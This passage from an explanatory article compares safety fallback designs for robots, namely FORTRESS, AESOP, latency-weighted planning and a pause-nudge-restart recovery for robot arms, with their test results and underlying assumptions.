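| GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% | 0.5 s |

The first row somewhat overstates FORTRESS's performance because it uses the best embedding model for each test, which was different each time. An engineer would need labeled examples of dangerous scenes to know which model to use, and FORTRESS is supposed to work without them. With Voyage AI's model in every test, FORTRESS averages 86%, barely above o3-mini's 84%, so its main advantage is speed.

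Balanced accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. On the ANYmal scenes, the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, while o4-mini missed none of the dangerous ones but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. For a robot near people, o4-mini might be the better choice if the robot could wait for its answer.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe route to a roof in more than 90% of attempts, and it failed only when every roof had a hazard on it. An adapted version of AESOP flew too close to hazards such as a fire engine or a rooftop party. A third method kept 4 m away from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no route. All three used the same route planner and way of finding landing sites, so the test compares only how they chose what to avoid. It does not test AESOP's handling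 of delay.

The team also flew a real drone among buildings whose roofs held a fire, a ladder with caution tape, and parked vehicles. It avoided those roofs and landed on a roof garden. This shows that the parts work together on a small onboard computer, but the paper gives no success rate for the flights.

### Using an answer that arrives late

For a robot that only has to choose among ordinary routes, Peng and colleagues propose a simpler solution. Their sidewalk robot never waits for the vision-language model. A fast planner produces new candidate routes 5 to 20 times a second, and when the model's choice arrives, the software gives an advantage to current routes that resemble it:

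score = planner's score + λ × e^(−Δt/τ) × similarity to the model's choice

Here Δt is the age of the answer, λ sets how much weight the model's answer gets, and τ sets how quickly that weight fades. If τ is 4 seconds, an answer keeps 61% of its weight after 2 seconds and 14% after 8 seconds.

In simulations with a deliberately weakened planner, the robot succeeded in more than 80% of runs at delays of up to 5 seconds. When it followed the model's outdated route directly, its success rate fell sharply once delays exceeded 2 seconds. On difficult recorded scenes, the model's choices averaged 1.16 m from a human operator's path, compared with 1.64 m for the planner's. The planner did better on routine scenes, which is a good reason to combine the two.

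This approach assumes that the planner's own choice is safe enough to follow until the answer arrives. If the robot is heading for a hazard that the planner does not recognise, the robot may reach it before then. AESOP suits such cases better because it changes the robot's motion as soon as the detector raises an alarm.

### Pause, nudge, then start again

A robot arm on a table can often afford to try things out. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, skip diagnosis altogether. Their detector compares each wrist-camera image with stored images from normal attempts. If the image is too unusual, the arm tries three responses in order and moves on to the next only if the anomaly persists:

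1. Pause for four to five seconds.
2. Move the gripper by about 2 cm.
3. Return to a starting position like those that led to success before, and try the task again.

In the first task, the arm had to reach a door handle while the experimenters blocked its view or otherwise disturbed it. It failed all 20 trials without the detector and recovery steps, and succeeded in 15 with them. The result was much less clear in the second task, where a general-purpose policy called Octo had to put an object in a bowl. Octo succeeded in 14 of 25 trials without disturbances, 12 of 25 with them, and 15 of 25 with disturbances and recovery, but the three-trial gain from recovery could easily be chance.

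| Response | Door handle: attempts | Door handle: successes | Bowl: attempts | Bowl: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Small movement | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Return to start | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Returning to the start worked most often, but the fixed order makes the responses hard to compare. In the bowl task, the experimenters removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, so the pause usually ended too early. The disturbance may have gone by the time the arm returned to its starting position. A ten-second pause might have worked as well. Santhanam and colleagues recommend testing each response separately.

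False alarms, often caused by images blurred by the arm's motion, partly explain the many attempts. In a separate test, the detector caught 82% of unusual images and 74% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 7.5% of normal images. An attempt of 100 steps could therefore trigger seven or eight false alarms, each with a pause of several seconds. The detector also missed some collisions with the door handle, and these misses caused most of the remaining failures in that task.

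### What makes a fallback safe

The three designs rely on different assumptions about their fallbacks:

| Design | Fallback | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP | A region defined in advance | The robot can stay there safely, and the answer arrives within K |
| FORTRESS | A site found during the task | The list of failures covers the real hazards, and the cameras detect them |
| Three-step recovery | A pause, a small movement or a new start | Waiting and moving do not make things worse |

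The last assumption is reasonable for an arm that has lost sight of a door handle, but it fails if the arm is holding a hot pan over someone's hand or if the small movement pushes the gripper into a vase. Trying the mildest response first saves time only if the situation is still recoverable when the robot reaches the third response.

AESOP's language model can reject an occupied landing site, as it did in the hardware test, but the proof assumes that every recovery region is safe. FORTRESS checks both the site and the route. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the FORTRESS test as checking whether a new fallback is close to a known failure state, so the test could miss a hazard that doesn't resemble any of those states.

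FORTRESS also has a proof that the robot will keep its distance from all classified hazards and reach its site if the planner finds a route and the robot follows it closely enough. Like AESOP's proof, it does not cover hazards the software has missed, such as the pedestrian under Cruise's taxi when it pulled over. Ganai and colleagues mostly use fixed sites and fixed safety distances, so moving traffic would be hard to handle, although FORTRESS did switch landing sites in a simple simulation with a falling skydiver.
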